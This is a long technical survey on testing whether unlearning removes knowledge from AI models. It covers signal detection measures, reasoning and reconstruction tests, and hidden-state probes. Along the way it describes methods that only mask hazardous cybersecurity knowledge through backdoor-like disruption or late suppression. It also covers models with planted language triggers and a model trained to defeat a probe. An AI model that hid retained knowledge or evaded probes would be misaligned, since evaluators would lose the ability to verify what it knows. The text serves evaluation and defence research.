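This is strong evidence against using the letter score alone, but the count is coarse. Random ranking would put the correct text first 25% of the time, so a checkpoint could score well above chance and still fall outside the 14. 凤凰网 reports rates of 32% to 47% for the K-FADE and CUT methods. If those rates use the same measure, these checkpoints are among the other nine, but they are still above chance and have not forgotten everything.

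Selecting questions that the original model answered correctly affects the rate in two ways. If the original scored 45% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest at random, it knew about 27% and guessed another 18% correctly, so around 40% of the selected questions were lucky guesses. Even a model that had lost nothing might not rank the correct text first on those. The selection also favours questions whose options give the answer away, which a model without the knowledge could get right too. Scoring a reference model on the same questions would show the size of this second effect, but neither press account gives such a score.

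Infobae and 凤凰网 describe two mechanisms behind the low letter scores. Shone and Dunlap compare one of them, state disruption, to a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular kind of input triggers. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity. Infobae reports that after unlearning, certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on such text but stayed weak on other text. Their activity adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer without removing the knowledge. The methods that did best on the standard test worked this way.

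The other mechanism is late suppression. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method designed to withstand further training), the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. This is closer to output gating, though the damage affects other text as well as the targeted cybersecurity text. 凤凰网 reports that neurons already active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times stronger, and hundreds of times stronger with TAR.

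Both accounts rest on an experiment as well as a comparison of activity levels. In some checkpoints, undoing the changes to a small group of neurons brought back lost answers, while Infobae reports that doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. That control makes it much more likely that the selected neurons caused the low scores. However, the experiment covers only some of the checkpoints, and the post itself says that most of the methods "appear to" hide hazardous knowledge.

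The 23 checkpoints are a sample of public releases, so 14 of 23 is not an estimate of how often unlearning fails in general. The study also did not measure whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack. Ranking a correct sentence above three wrong ones is much easier than planning and carrying out a task.

The standard test may lead developers to choose methods that only block output. A method that adds noise whenever it detects the subject does well on this test because it gets a low letter score and leaves other abilities nearly untouched. Infobae reports the researchers' view that a method that erased the information might do worse, because it could also damage connected knowledge. Standard scores on the retained material can also miss damage. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues steered the hidden states of 16 backdoored models and found that multiple-choice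 benchmarks can fail to detect the harm that steering does to written answers.

### Yes, no and invented items

A recognition question tells the model that one of the options is correct, but an existence question leaves it free to deny the target.

Suppose an unlearned model answers "no" when asked whether Ross River virus, a real virus, exists. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may answer "no" to every question about viruses. To tell these apart, the tester also asks about lures, which are invented or absent items. "Marlow River virus" would be a reasonable lure, since many viruses are named after rivers. A random string of letters would be a poor one, because the model could reject it by its spelling.

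The lures have to come from the target's own subject. An intervention may make the model reluctant to confirm anything about viruses but leave it willing to confirm the names of cities, so invented cities would not reveal the change. Real items from the retain set show whether the reluctance extends beyond the target. The tester can also reverse the question and ask whether "Ross River virus" is an invented name. A model that answers "no" to everything would then affirm that the virus exists.

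### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes/no judgements, separates the ability to tell real items from lures and the willingness to answer "yes". Let H be the hit rate, the share of real targets to which the model answers "yes", and F the false-alarm rate, the share of lures to which it does. The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.645. Then

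d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The sensitivity d′ is 0 if the model answers "yes" equally often to targets and lures, and it rises as the model separates them better. The criterion c is 0 if the model is as likely to miss a target as to accept a lure. A positive c means the model is biased toward answering "no".

The formulas assume that each item gives the model some amount of evidence, and that the model answers "yes" when that amount is above a threshold. They also assume that the amounts for targets and for lures follow two normal curves of equal width. d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, and the criterion is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between those centres.

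Consider a model that accepts 95% of real targets before an intervention and 40% afterwards. Its false alarms fall from 5% to 1%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| z(H) | 1.645 | −0.253 |
| z(F) | −1.645 | −2.326 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 3.29 | 2.07 |
| Criterion c | 0 | 1.29 |

Much of the apparent forgetting is a bias toward answering "no". If the sensitivity had fallen to 2.07 and the criterion had stayed at 0, the model would still have accepted 85% of the targets. If only the criterion had changed, the hit rate would have been 64%. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would overestimate the loss of knowledge, putting it at more than half.

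The residual score R from the previous section depends on whether it is calculated from hit rates or from d′. Suppose a reference model cannot tell real targets from lures and accepts 5% of each, so its d′ is 0. R is then (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 0.39, using hit rates, and 2.07 / 3.29, or 0.63, using d′.

Measuring a low false-alarm rate precisely takes many lures. With 100 targets and 100 lures, the standard error of the d′ of 2.07 is about 0.4. Most of that error comes from the lures, because a false-alarm rate of 1% is a single "yes" in 100 answers. With 1,000 lures, the standard error falls to about 0.17. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so testers usually add 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of questions before dividing.

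A tester who can see the model's probabilities can avoid the threshold by computing log p(yes) − log p(no) for each item and taking the AUROC between targets and lures. Under the same assumptions, the AUROC in the example falls only from 0.99 to 0.93.

The analysis can go wrong if the intervention makes the model deny the target specifically. If the model accepts 20% of the lures but only 1% of the real targets, d′ is −1.48. The model still distinguishes targets from lures, but its answers are reversed. A weaker version of the same intervention could make the two acceptance rates equal, giving a d′ of 0 even though the model recognises every target. A d′ near 0 is therefore consistent with lost knowledge but does not prove it.

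### Naming a face and confirming it

Models that take both images and text allow a direct comparison between open questions and presence questions. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tried to make a model with 3 billion parameters forget three of ten public figures (Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne). The open question was "What's the name of the person in this image?" and the presence question was "Is the person in the image…?", completed with the correct name. In a second task, the model had to forget dogs and elephants but remember giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people.

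The paper's method, HFRU, has two stages, and both mainly change the part of the model that processes the picture. The first stage trains the model on captions that replace the correct names or animals with other ones. The second uses reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of replies that earn a reward. For faces the model was meant to forget, a reply lost points if it contained the person's name and gained points if it contained the word "sorry".

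The table below converts the paper's forgetting scores into the share of pictures for which the model gave the correct name or answered "yes".

| Model and task | Forgotten, named | Forgotten, "yes" | Retained, named | Retained, "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, faces | 77.67% | 98.67% | 80.57% | 99.29% |
| Gradient ascent, faces | 0.00% | 94.67% | 0.00% | 97.29% |
| NPO, faces | 1.33% | 98.67% | 3.71% | 98.86% |
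| Second stage only, faces | 0.33% | 49.67% | 99.43% | 99.86% |
| Full HFRU, faces | 0.33% | 3.67% | 99.71% | 99.29% |
| SimNPO, animals and objects | 21.25% | 0.50% | 79.43% | 0.86% |

The gap is clearest in the model that had only the second stage of training. It named almost none of the forgotten faces but confirmed about half of them, and it performed excellently on the retained faces. Its forgetting score on open questions was 99.67%, but the training had rewarded apologies in reply to such questions, so the score largely measured whether the model had learned to apologise.

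Presence questions need a control because a model may answer "no" whatever the picture shows. After unlearning with SimNPO, a model appeared to have forgotten 99.5% of the dogs and elephants, but it also answered "yes" to fewer than 1% of the presence questions about things it was supposed to keep. When asked to describe those same retained pictures, it mentioned the right thing 79% of the time. Most of the apparent forgetting was therefore a general tendency to answer "no".

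The gradient ascent model named none of the faces but confirmed nearly all of them when asked whether the person was present. It may have recognised the faces without being able to produce the names, or it may have answered "yes" to any name. The paper's scoring cannot distinguish these possibilities, because every presence question is about a person or thing that is actually in the picture, which leaves no false-alarm rate to measure. The original model's results are ambiguous in the same way, since it confirmed 99% of the faces but named only about 80%.

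The missing questions would be easy to add. Each photograph of Christie could also be shown with the question "Is the person in the image George Osborne?", and with ten people there are nine wrong names for each picture. If the model from the second stage accepts 5% of the wrong names, its hit rate of 49.67% gives a d′ of 1.64, so it still recognises the forgotten faces fairly well. If it accepts half of them, d′ is about 0.

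The full method looks much better on presence questions, and its high "yes" rate on retained faces rules out a general reluctance to answer "yes". But a reluctance limited to the forgotten faces would produce the same figures. The scoring also counts any reply other than "yes" as forgetting, including an apology. Jia and colleagues do report one result that favours changing only the visual part, a sharp drop in forgetting on presence questions when they also trained the language part.

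### An internal signal of familiarity

Both kinds of behavioural test need the model to answer. Yamashita and colleagues instead looked for a signal inside the model that distinguishes names the model knows from names it does not. They fed the hidden state at the last token of each name into a sparse autoencoder and recorded which features were active. The known names belonged to people likely to appear in the training data, such as Harry Potter, and the unknown names were invented, such as Jaime Vasquez.

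For each feature j, they computed

sⱼ = (share of known names that activate j) − (share of unknown names that activate j)

A feature with a high s is a sign of familiarity, and one with a strongly negative s is a sign of unfamiliarity. The features used for unlearning had s above 0.4 or below −0.4. A single feature near either threshold is a weak detector. For example, a feature active for 60% of known names and 20% of unknown ones would have a d′ of only 1.1.

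To see what gradient ascent does to these features, the researchers trained the Llama model until it either gave no correct answers about a target or had made 200 passes through the training text. They took the five strongest features of each kind in every layer and averaged their activity over 20 forgotten people. The familiarity features became somewhat less active, but the unfamiliarity features, which should have become more active, did not. The model gave no correct answers, yet its hidden states did not look like those for a name it had never seen. The words most closely associated with each person could still be read from the hidden state about as well as before.

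That result makes it hard to attribute the model's silence to ignorance, but the features are an imperfect measure. The names of famous people and invented authors differ in how common they are and how they break into tokens, and a feature may respond to those differences rather than to whether the model has read about the person. Lures matched on both properties would reduce this problem, as they do in a yes/no test.

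Yamashita and colleagues' method trains the model to lower the familiarity features and raise the unfamiliarity features. The features did move that way, but this shows only that the training met its objective. A tester using such features as evidence should identify them with new names and keep them out of the training. The model may also still recall facts about a name that seems unfamiliar to it. When the researchers stopped training early enough to protect other knowledge, the Llama model still answered 46.8% of the test questions about its targets correctly, down from 81.1%.

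### What these tests leave open

If a model does no better than the reference model on either the recognition or the existence test, it fails to connect the target's name or wording with its knowledge. But these tests name the target or display the answer, and those words may trigger the disruption. Such a model might answer that Ross River virus does not exist, yet still give correct advice to a traveller with symptoms of the infection, as long as the prompt doesn't name the virus.

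## Testing reasoning and reconstruction

A reasoning item leaves the target out of the question and the answer, so the model has to supply it as an unstated intermediate step. In the traveller's case, the symptoms point to the virus, and the virus determines the advice. A model that has lost the connection should advise no better than one that never learned it.

### A birthplace and a currency

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on biographies of invented authors, then tries to make it forget where some of them were born. One of those birthplaces is Daniel Marsh's, which is Gaborone, Botswana, where the currency is the pula. The tester asks where Marsh was born and then, in a separate conversation, asks for the currency of the country he was born in. To answer the currency question without guessing, the model must still connect Marsh with Gaborone or Botswana. The tester also asks what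 currency people use in Gaborone, to check that the model can link the city to the pula.

Suppose the scores over several hundred forgotten authors come out like this:

| Question | Original | Unlearned | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In which city was Marsh born? | 95% | 3% | 4% |
| Which currency do people use in Gaborone? | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Which currency does Marsh's country of birth use? | 60% | 40% | 8% |

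The residual score R is about 0 for the birthplace question but (40 − 8) / (60 − 8), or 0.62, for the question about Marsh's country. The model has stopped naming the city but still uses it. If its score on Gaborone's currency had fallen to 50%, a low score on the combined question could just mean that the intervention had damaged its knowledge of geography. The tester should then compare the models only on authors for whom every model gets the currency step right.

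A model can sometimes answer correctly by guessing. If it always replies "the euro", it will be right about every author from a country that uses the euro, so it is better to use currencies that only one country issues and to spread the authors evenly over many countries. Names can also give the answer away, as Al-Kuwaiti's surname may have done. The tester can ask the same question about invented authors who appear in no training text to see which currencies the model guesses by default.

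Other facts in the biography are harder to rule out. If Marsh set a novel in the Kalahari, and the developer wanted the model to keep that fact, the reference model's training data should include it too. The tester should also search the training text for the answers. A sentence saying that Marsh sold his first story for 200 pula would let the model connect him with the currency without using his birthplace.

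The original model may fail the combined question even though it knows each part. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), cited in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026), call this the two-hop curse: language models trained on A → B and on B → C fail to learn A → C. If the original model scores barely above the reference on the combined question, the tester needs easier combinations or a more capable model.

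Some multi-step tests put the forgotten fact at the end of the chain. *GONE* (2026) uses templates that prompt a language model to write two-step and three-step questions whose short answer is exactly the forgotten item, which the question must not include. For Marsh, such a question might ask for the birthplace of the person who wrote a particular novel. The varied wording is useful, but the correct answer is still "Gaborone", so a gate that blocks that word would pass the test.

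*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) criticises earlier multi-step benchmarks for relying mainly on chains and adds other logical structures. A simple alternative to a chain is to ask whether Marsh and another author come from the same country. The model can answer yes or no without naming a place, though guessing gets half the questions right.

### French understood but not written

A language is a convenient target for this kind of comparison because a model can understand French without writing it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), identified and suppressed a sparse autoencoder feature specific to French in Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The study measured how well the model produced, understood and translated French, and how well it did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects.

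Inhibiting this single feature suppressed French production but left comprehension and the MMLU score intact. The abstract gives no figures for these effects, so "intact" could include a small loss. It also reports no separate result for translation. The researchers conclude that the ability to understand French and the tendency to generate it are mechanistically decoupled. They call feature-based interventions shallow because these bias the model's output without changing its knowledge.

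If the description is right, this is output gating, and the comprehension test reveals it. A question about a French passage that is answered with a letter works like the currency question, because the model has to use its French to reach an answer that contains none. A model with no French could get some of these right by recognizing words similar to English or Spanish ones, but it would have scored lower than the original model, and this model apparently didn't.

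The result may not extend to other kinds of knowledge. A model that writes several languages has to choose one for each reply, and the feature may control that choice. Recalling facts about a virus involves no obvious choice of this kind, so a feature tied to those facts could function differently.

It is also unclear how much of the model's French the edit could have affected. Some languages have several features of their own, and suppressing them together has more effect than suppressing them one at a time, so other French features may have supported comprehension here. A sparse autoencoder also rebuilds the hidden state h only approximately, as ĥ. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that no edit to the features can change the remainder, h − ĥ, and that the size of this remainder limits what such an analysis can establish. Surviving comprehension therefore shows that this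 edit was shallow, but a wider edit might impair comprehension too.

Results differ between two languages in one model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with planted triggers that switch their output from English to French or German. In a 1-billion-parameter model, suppressing selected features lowered the rate of triggered French by at least 80 percentage points at layers 2 to 8. The largest drop for German was 68 points, at layer 11. Adding the features' directions to prompts without a trigger was much less effective. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it produced French up to 54% of the time, but German at most 1% of the time. The models had seen much less German than French in training, which may explain the difference.

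The French study suppressed a feature, whereas some methods use features to guide a lasting change to the model. *CRISP* (2026), for example, persistently suppresses features across several layers, and its abstract reports that it removes harmful knowledge on the WMDP benchmark. The French researchers ask whether neuron-based edits and even fine-tuning are equally shallow, but they do not report a result. Someone could test CRISP the same way, by checking whether a model that fails questions about a hazardous subject can still use knowledge of that subject to answer questions that do not mention it.

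### Naming a concept and using it

In the French experiment, the model stopped producing something it could still use. An edit can also do the reverse, so that the model names a new concept but cannot use it in the rest of its reasoning.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, studied this in Mamba models, which carry a recurrent state, a running memory that they update at every token, alongside the usual hidden states. For each word, the researchers estimated a direction in these internal states that affects how likely the model is to say the word later. To replace Canada with Brazil, they took the unit directions a for Canada and b for Brazil and changed the state x to

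x + |x·a| (b − a)

When x·a is positive, this removes the part of the state that lies along Canada's direction and adds the same amount along Brazil's. Wang and Reid call the method sign-guarded steering. They compared it with an older method, coordinate exchange, which swaps the state's coordinates along the two directions.

The naming test prompted the model to name a member of a category, such as a country, and counted a success if the new concept was among its five most likely next tokens. The two-step test changed a concept that the model had to infer. In one item, changing Brazil to Mexico should change the answer to Spanish. The table also includes Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba layers with the attention layers of an ordinary language model.

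| Model and edit | New concept named | Two-step answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, exchange | 114 of 335 | 7 of 90 |
| Mamba-2, guarded | 333 of 335 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, guarded | 677 of 728 | 0 of 90 |
| Mamba-3, guarded, recurrent state only | 662 of 728 | 16 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5, exchange | 130 of 621 | 15 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5, guarded | 621 of 621 | 1 of 90 |

In Mamba-2, the better method nearly tripled the success rate on naming but made no real difference to the two-step questions. In Nemotron, naming went from 21% to 100%, while correct two-step answers fell to almost none. After guarded steering, the models often gave the new concept itself as the answer. For example, when Newton replaced Einstein in a question about a first name, the correct answer was "Isaac", so "Newton" was marked wrong.

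The two-step scores were low partly because the models were poor at these questions even before the edit. Unedited, Mamba-2 answered 25 of the 90 correctly, Mamba-3 answered 27 and Nemotron answered 49. The researchers also did not check whether the models knew the answers for the substituted concepts, as one would by asking about Gaborone's currency. So the gap between 333 of 335 and 6 of 90 overstates how much the edit failed. Comparisons within a model are more informative because the 90 questions stay the same. Mamba-3 named the new concept about equally often whether or not the edit included the ordinary hidden states, but it answered 16 two-step questions correctly in one case and none in the other.

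*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. Huang and Wang showed the model a Canadian flag and swapped the direction for the word "Canada" with the one for "Australia". When asked for the country, the model answered "Australia", but when asked for the capital, it still answered "Ottawa". Its answer for the capital changed to "Canberra" when they replaced up to 25 directions for each country, which for Canada included words such as "maple".

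That example changed both the directions and the editing method, but Huang and Wang found the same pattern when they kept the method fixed. Across pairs of flags, replacing the directions for a country's name and its variants redirected nearly every country answer but fewer than half of the capital answers. Replacing just the five directions that best reconstructed the model's hidden state for each country redirected nearly every capital answer as well. They excluded words for the capitals when choosing these directions, so the edit did not insert the answer directly. The model evidently represents a country in more of its hidden state than the part tied to the country's name.

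They also tested several uses of the same concept. When they changed Ireland to Tunisia, the currency code went from EUR to TND and the capital from Dublin to Tunis, but the internet domain and calling code did not change to Tunisia's. Over 51 pairs of countries, calling codes were the hardest to redirect. A tester who asks only about the currency might therefore conclude that the model had lost Marsh's birthplace, even though it could still use the birthplace to give, for example, the capital or the continent.

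Another of their experiments is closer to removal. For each flag, they asked the model the same question about the country's capital, once with the flag and once with a plain grey image, and kept the cases it answered correctly only with the flag. Copying the country-related part of the hidden state from the flag run to the grey run restored about 85% of the answers when they used their largest set of directions. But replacing that part of the flag run with its grey counterpart made only a small minority of answers wrong. The part was both sufficient to restore the answer and necessary for it in only 15% of cases. An intervention can therefore erase a component that can produce the answer without removing the answer, because other components also support it.

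An extension of the toy model shows why neither test's result predicts the other's. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, each +2 for Canada and −2 for Australia. The output step reads the first coordinate to name the country, and the step that looks up the capital reads the second. If the state starts as Canada, reversing the sign of the first coordinate makes the model name Australia but still give Ottawa, as in the flag example. Reversing only the second makes it name Canada but give Canberra. In a real model the two steps may also read the state at different layers, so an edit at layer 20 can come too late to affect a step that used the concept at layer 15.

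When two scores fall together, the evidence is weaker than it seems if both come from the same next-token probabilities. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured comprehension as a − b and production as a − c, where a, b and c are the average log-probabilities of the correct token, a competing token and the model's most likely token. Anything that lowers a lowers both scores. In its experiments, removing the shared term algebraically eliminated two thirds of the association between damage to comprehension and damage to production, and the remaining correlation of 0.13 was barely distinguishable from chance. Grading the currency answers as text and the birthplace by its log-probability would avoid this particular overlap.

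### Cues, fragments and fresh derivation

In a reconstruction test, the evaluator gives the model something to work from and asks it to produce the target again. The model may complete the target from a partial cue, combine fragments that survived the intervention, or derive the target from knowledge it was supposed to keep. All three routes can produce the same text, but they support different conclusions about whether the intervention removed the knowledge.

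A cue gives away part of the target. If the tester supplies "Daniel Marsh was born in the city of Gabo" and the model continues with "rone", this shows very little, because a model with no information about Marsh could do the same. With only the letter "G" as a cue, the unlearned model might give the correct continuation a probability of 0.30 and the reference model 0.02. That 15-fold advantage has to come from something other than the cue. The tester can start without a cue, add one letter at a time, and record how many letters each model needs. When another language model grades the completions, it should give credit only for what the cue left out. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) uses this as the core principle of its grading instructions.

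A model may be able to infer a removed fact from several related facts, even if each is only weak evidence. Suppose the model has lost the sentence that gives Marsh's birthplace, Gaborone, but retains the name of the river near his school, the language his neighbours spoke and the railway his father worked for. If 200 cities are equally likely initially and each fact makes Gaborone five times as likely relative to the other cities, one fact raises its probability from 0.5% to about 2.5%. All three facts, if independent, raise it to about 39%.

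Whether this counts against the developer depends on what the developer claimed in writing to have removed. If the target was everything about Marsh, the developer should also have removed the facts about the river, the language and the railway, and a reference model that never saw the biography will not have them. If the target was only the birthplace, the reference model also has those facts and can reach 39% in the same way.

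Nobody can derive Marsh's birthplace from general knowledge, because whoever invented him could have chosen any city. Arbitrary facts like this are therefore good material for reconstruction tests. But someone who has never seen a particular theorem, algorithm or method of making a chemical may still be able to work it out, so a correct reconstruction may reflect the model's ability to reason rather than its memory.

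### Removing the supporting knowledge too

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, August 2025), a position paper with no experiments, proposes turning this difficulty into a test of scientific discovery. The test would remove a known result from a model and then check whether the model can work it out again. Success would show that the model can generate knowledge as well as repeat it.

Yang's proposal requires unlearning a "forget-closure" for the result T. This set contains direct statements of T, paraphrases, lemmas that lead to it, chains of reasoning that reconstruct it indirectly, and other formulations that give the same answer. The tester then checks for leaks with paraphrased and multi-step questions, probes of the hidden states, and attempts to bring the material back through prompting or a little fine-tuning. Next, the model receives permitted axioms and tools and tries to derive T. The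 tester checks its answer with a proof assistant such as Lean, which verifies every step of a formal proof, or with a hidden set of program tests.

One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a longer text without going back over characters it has already matched. The developer would remove the algorithm along with its explanations, code templates and prerequisites. The model would then have to design an efficient search from first principles, and the tester would check the search's correctness and running time.

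It is hard to decide what the closure should include. The axioms of a mathematical theory entail all its theorems, so a rule that removes everything from which T follows would also remove the axioms. Yang avoids this by permitting certain axioms and tools, but someone still has to decide which lemmas to remove and which to keep. A developer who claims to have removed knowledge from a model faces the same decision. If the supporting knowledge stays, the model may be able to rebuild the target, but removing it may damage abilities that the developer promised to keep.

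The proposal also depends on a kind of unlearning that cannot yet be done reliably. If the model proves the theorem, it may have derived the result or used knowledge the intervention failed to remove. Failure is also ambiguous, because removing the lemmas may have damaged the model's general ability to write proofs. Yang would check for this damage with unrelated benchmarks such as part of MMLU, but a broad multiple-choice exam could easily miss a loss of skill at proofs.

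### Telling derivation from memory

Yang has to rule out memory to establish ability. Someone testing a removal claim has to rule out that the model worked out the answer before concluding that it remembered it. Comparing the model with the reference model makes this possible, but the reference model needs the same general ability and permitted knowledge, and the same axioms, tools and number of attempts.

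Suppose the unlearned model produces a working version of the search algorithm in 60% of 50 attempts. If the reference model also succeeds in about 60%, the result gives no evidence that the intervention failed. If the reference model succeeds in 30%, the difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The unlearned model may still just be better at programming. To check this, the tester gives both models problems of similar difficulty that neither has seen. If both solve about a third of them, the extra 30 points on the search algorithm probably come from surviving knowledge of it.

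Most algorithms involve arbitrary choices, such as variable names, the order of steps or the value of a constant, and these can also help distinguish recall from reasoning. A model that works out the method afresh is unlikely to make the same choices as the forgotten text. If the unlearned model repeatedly makes them and the reference model does not, the unlearned model is probably remembering the text.

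Some targets, such as an algorithm that appears in thousands of textbooks and websites, have no usable reference model. A developer can instead fine-tune the model on an invented target, remove it with the same method and test whether any of it remains. This gives a clean comparison, but a recently added fact may be easier to remove than one that appeared throughout the model's training.

### Answers that the model writes its way to

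A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has an advantage on all these tests, because each token it writes becomes part of its input. It can write that Marsh comes from Gaborone, then that Gaborone is in Botswana, after which it only has to recall Botswana's currency. To answer immediately, it would have to combine these steps internally. A model that fails the currency question without written reasoning but passes with it may have the same knowledge both times.

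The tester should therefore run every model both with and without reasoning. Suppose the original model scores 60% when it must answer at once and the reference model scores 8%. If the unlearned model scores 70% when it may reason first, comparing it with those scores gives an R of (70 − 8) / (60 − 8), or 1.19, which wrongly suggests that the intervention added knowledge. If the original scores 92% with reasoning and the reference scores 10%, the correct R is (70 − 10) / (92 − 10), or 0.73.

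Writing also lets a model use recognition to find an answer it cannot recall directly. A model that cannot produce "Gaborone" when asked for Marsh's birthplace may be able to list the capitals of Africa and recognize that Gaborone fits Marsh best. This is evidence that some knowledge remains, because a model that never learned the birthplace could make the same list but would have no reason to prefer Gaborone. But this ability differs from immediate recall, and an evaluation that reports only the final answer does not distinguish them. Repeated attempts have a similar effect when a proof checker or program tests identify the successes. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

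The reasoning may contain the target even if the answer doesn't. *CiPO* (2026), which proposes an unlearning method for models that reason in writing, includes a score for this. A second language model, the judge, receives the forgotten fact, the question and the written reasoning, and rates from 0 to 1 how much the reasoning retains, reconstructs or hints at the fact. If the tested model writes in its reasoning that Marsh comes from Gaborone and then answers "I don't know", the score should be close to 1. But because the judge is given the correct answer, it may also count a list of all the African capitals as a hint, since Gaborone is on it. Scoring the reference model's reasoning with the same judge shows how often that happens.

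## Reading the hidden states directly

The behavioural measures all depend on tokens the model writes or scores, and an intervention can interfere at that step. A tester who has the weights can instead run the model on a question, save its hidden states and look for the target there. The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes w·h + b from a hidden state h and predicts "yes" if the result is above zero. Training the probe sets w and b but leaves the language model unchanged.

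### Training a linear probe

Suppose a developer claims that a model's hidden states no longer carry the birthplaces of some invented authors, including Daniel Marsh. The tester could train a probe to predict from those states whether an author was born in Africa. The tester asks the model for each author's birthplace and saves the hidden state at the last token of the question, since a later state could carry the answer merely because the model had just written it. The information can be in different layers and positions, so the tester should save states from every layer and also try other positions, such as the last token of the name.

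Next, the tester divides the authors into training, validation and test groups, keeping each author's questions together. Dividing the questions instead would invalidate the test. If each author has five differently worded questions, four of Marsh's could go into training with the label "Africa". The probe could then get the fifth right just by recognising his name, even if the model had never learned his birthplace. When all five questions are in the test group, the probe can succeed only if Marsh's hidden state has something in common with those of other African-born authors.

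A high score on the training authors is not evidence that the knowledge remains. If the hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, on almost any 4,097 examples. The tester therefore uses the validation authors to choose the layer and the penalty on large weights, and scores the probe on the test authors only at the end. Choosing the layer by its test score would inflate the result. Suppose there are 100 test authors, half of them African-born. A useless probe would be right 50% of the time on average, with a standard error of 5 points, but the best of 32 independent useless probes would average about 60%.

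The tester trains the probe on the altered model's states, then repeats the procedure on the original model and the reference model. If the probe scores low on the original, it is too weak to detect the birthplaces. If it scores high on the reference, it can use other cues, such as surnames typical of one region. As a further control, the tester gives each author a random label, the same for all five questions. Accuracy should then fall to about 50%. If it stays high, test authors also appear in the probe's training data.

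In *Learning to Read Out*, a study of how language models acquire abilities during pretraining, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied similar controls. For nearly all their probes, they kept prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names on the same side of the train-test split. They also trained probes on an untrained model, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers. With shuffled labels, accuracy stayed below 56%.

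### Why an old probe can fail where a new one succeeds

A probe trained before the intervention reads a particular direction in the hidden state, and the intervention may move the information to another. Suppose it changes every state from h to h′ = Ah + c, where A is a matrix with an inverse. The old probe now computes w·(Ah + c) + b, which may have little to do with the label. But a new probe with

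w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·c

gives w′·h′ + b′ = w·h + b, exactly the old probe's score before the intervention. The new probe needs no more capacity than the old one. Such shifts occur in practice. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a small language model to defeat a probe and had to refit the probe every 25 steps, because the direction it read moved as the model changed.

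The old probe is still worth running because its success is stronger evidence than a new probe's. It wasn't trained on the altered model, so if it still works, the information is in the same place and form as before. If only the new probe works, the intervention probably moved the information, as state disruption does.

### Class centres and the retrained model

In a nearest-class-centre test, the tester averages the hidden states of each class and assigns each new state to the class with the closest average. Because the test has no weights to fit, it is less likely than a probe to rely on accidental patterns, but it can't separate classes that have the same average and differ only in shape or spread.

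*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (April 2026) used both methods on image classifiers. The table gives results for ResNet-18 networks that had to forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The researchers trained the linear probes on all ten classes, as in *Erased, but Not Gone*. The residual scores R are calculated from the paper's accuracies, with the retrained model as the floor.

| Model | Own output, forgotten class | Linear probe | Nearest centre | R, probe | R, centre |
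|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98% | 94.02% | 93.99% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 77.35% | 47.06% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 92.57% | 93.70% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Random-label | 0.00% | 92.49% | 80.25% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| UNSIR | 0.48% | 85.29% | 62.72% | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 74.79% | 55.30% | −0.15 | 0.18 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00% | 67.09% | 52.00% | −0.62 | 0.11 |
| SVD | 0.00% | 61.80% | 34.54% | −0.93 | −0.27 |

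Random-label trains the network to give random wrong answers for the forgotten class, and SalUn does the same while updating only the weights that seem most relevant. By either test, both methods leave most of the original network's advantage in the hidden states. The title's "illusion" fits these two methods well but fits SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SVD much less well, because a probe of the networks they produce does no better than a probe of a network that never saw the class.

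On one-class forgetting in CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, the probe scored 75.0% on the original network and 85.2% on the retrained one. Because the retrained network scored higher, the probe cannot detect removal in this setting. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, found a similar difference between the two datasets. When they tried to recover the forgotten class from class prototypes, three variants of random-label unlearning scored about 52 points above the retrained network on CIFAR-10 but close to it on CIFAR-100. It made no measurable difference whether the method updated SalUn's selected weights, a random set of equal size or all the weights.

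Most of the gap between output and probe in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* comes from the last layer. In the original network, the output weights for each class point towards that class's average hidden state. After unlearning, this remains true only for the retained classes. When the researchers applied Random-label to the output layer alone, accuracy was 0.00% on the forgotten class and 93.39% on the others, slightly better than the 92.93% from changing the whole network. The hidden states in that version are identical to the original's, so putting the old output layer back would restore the original model.

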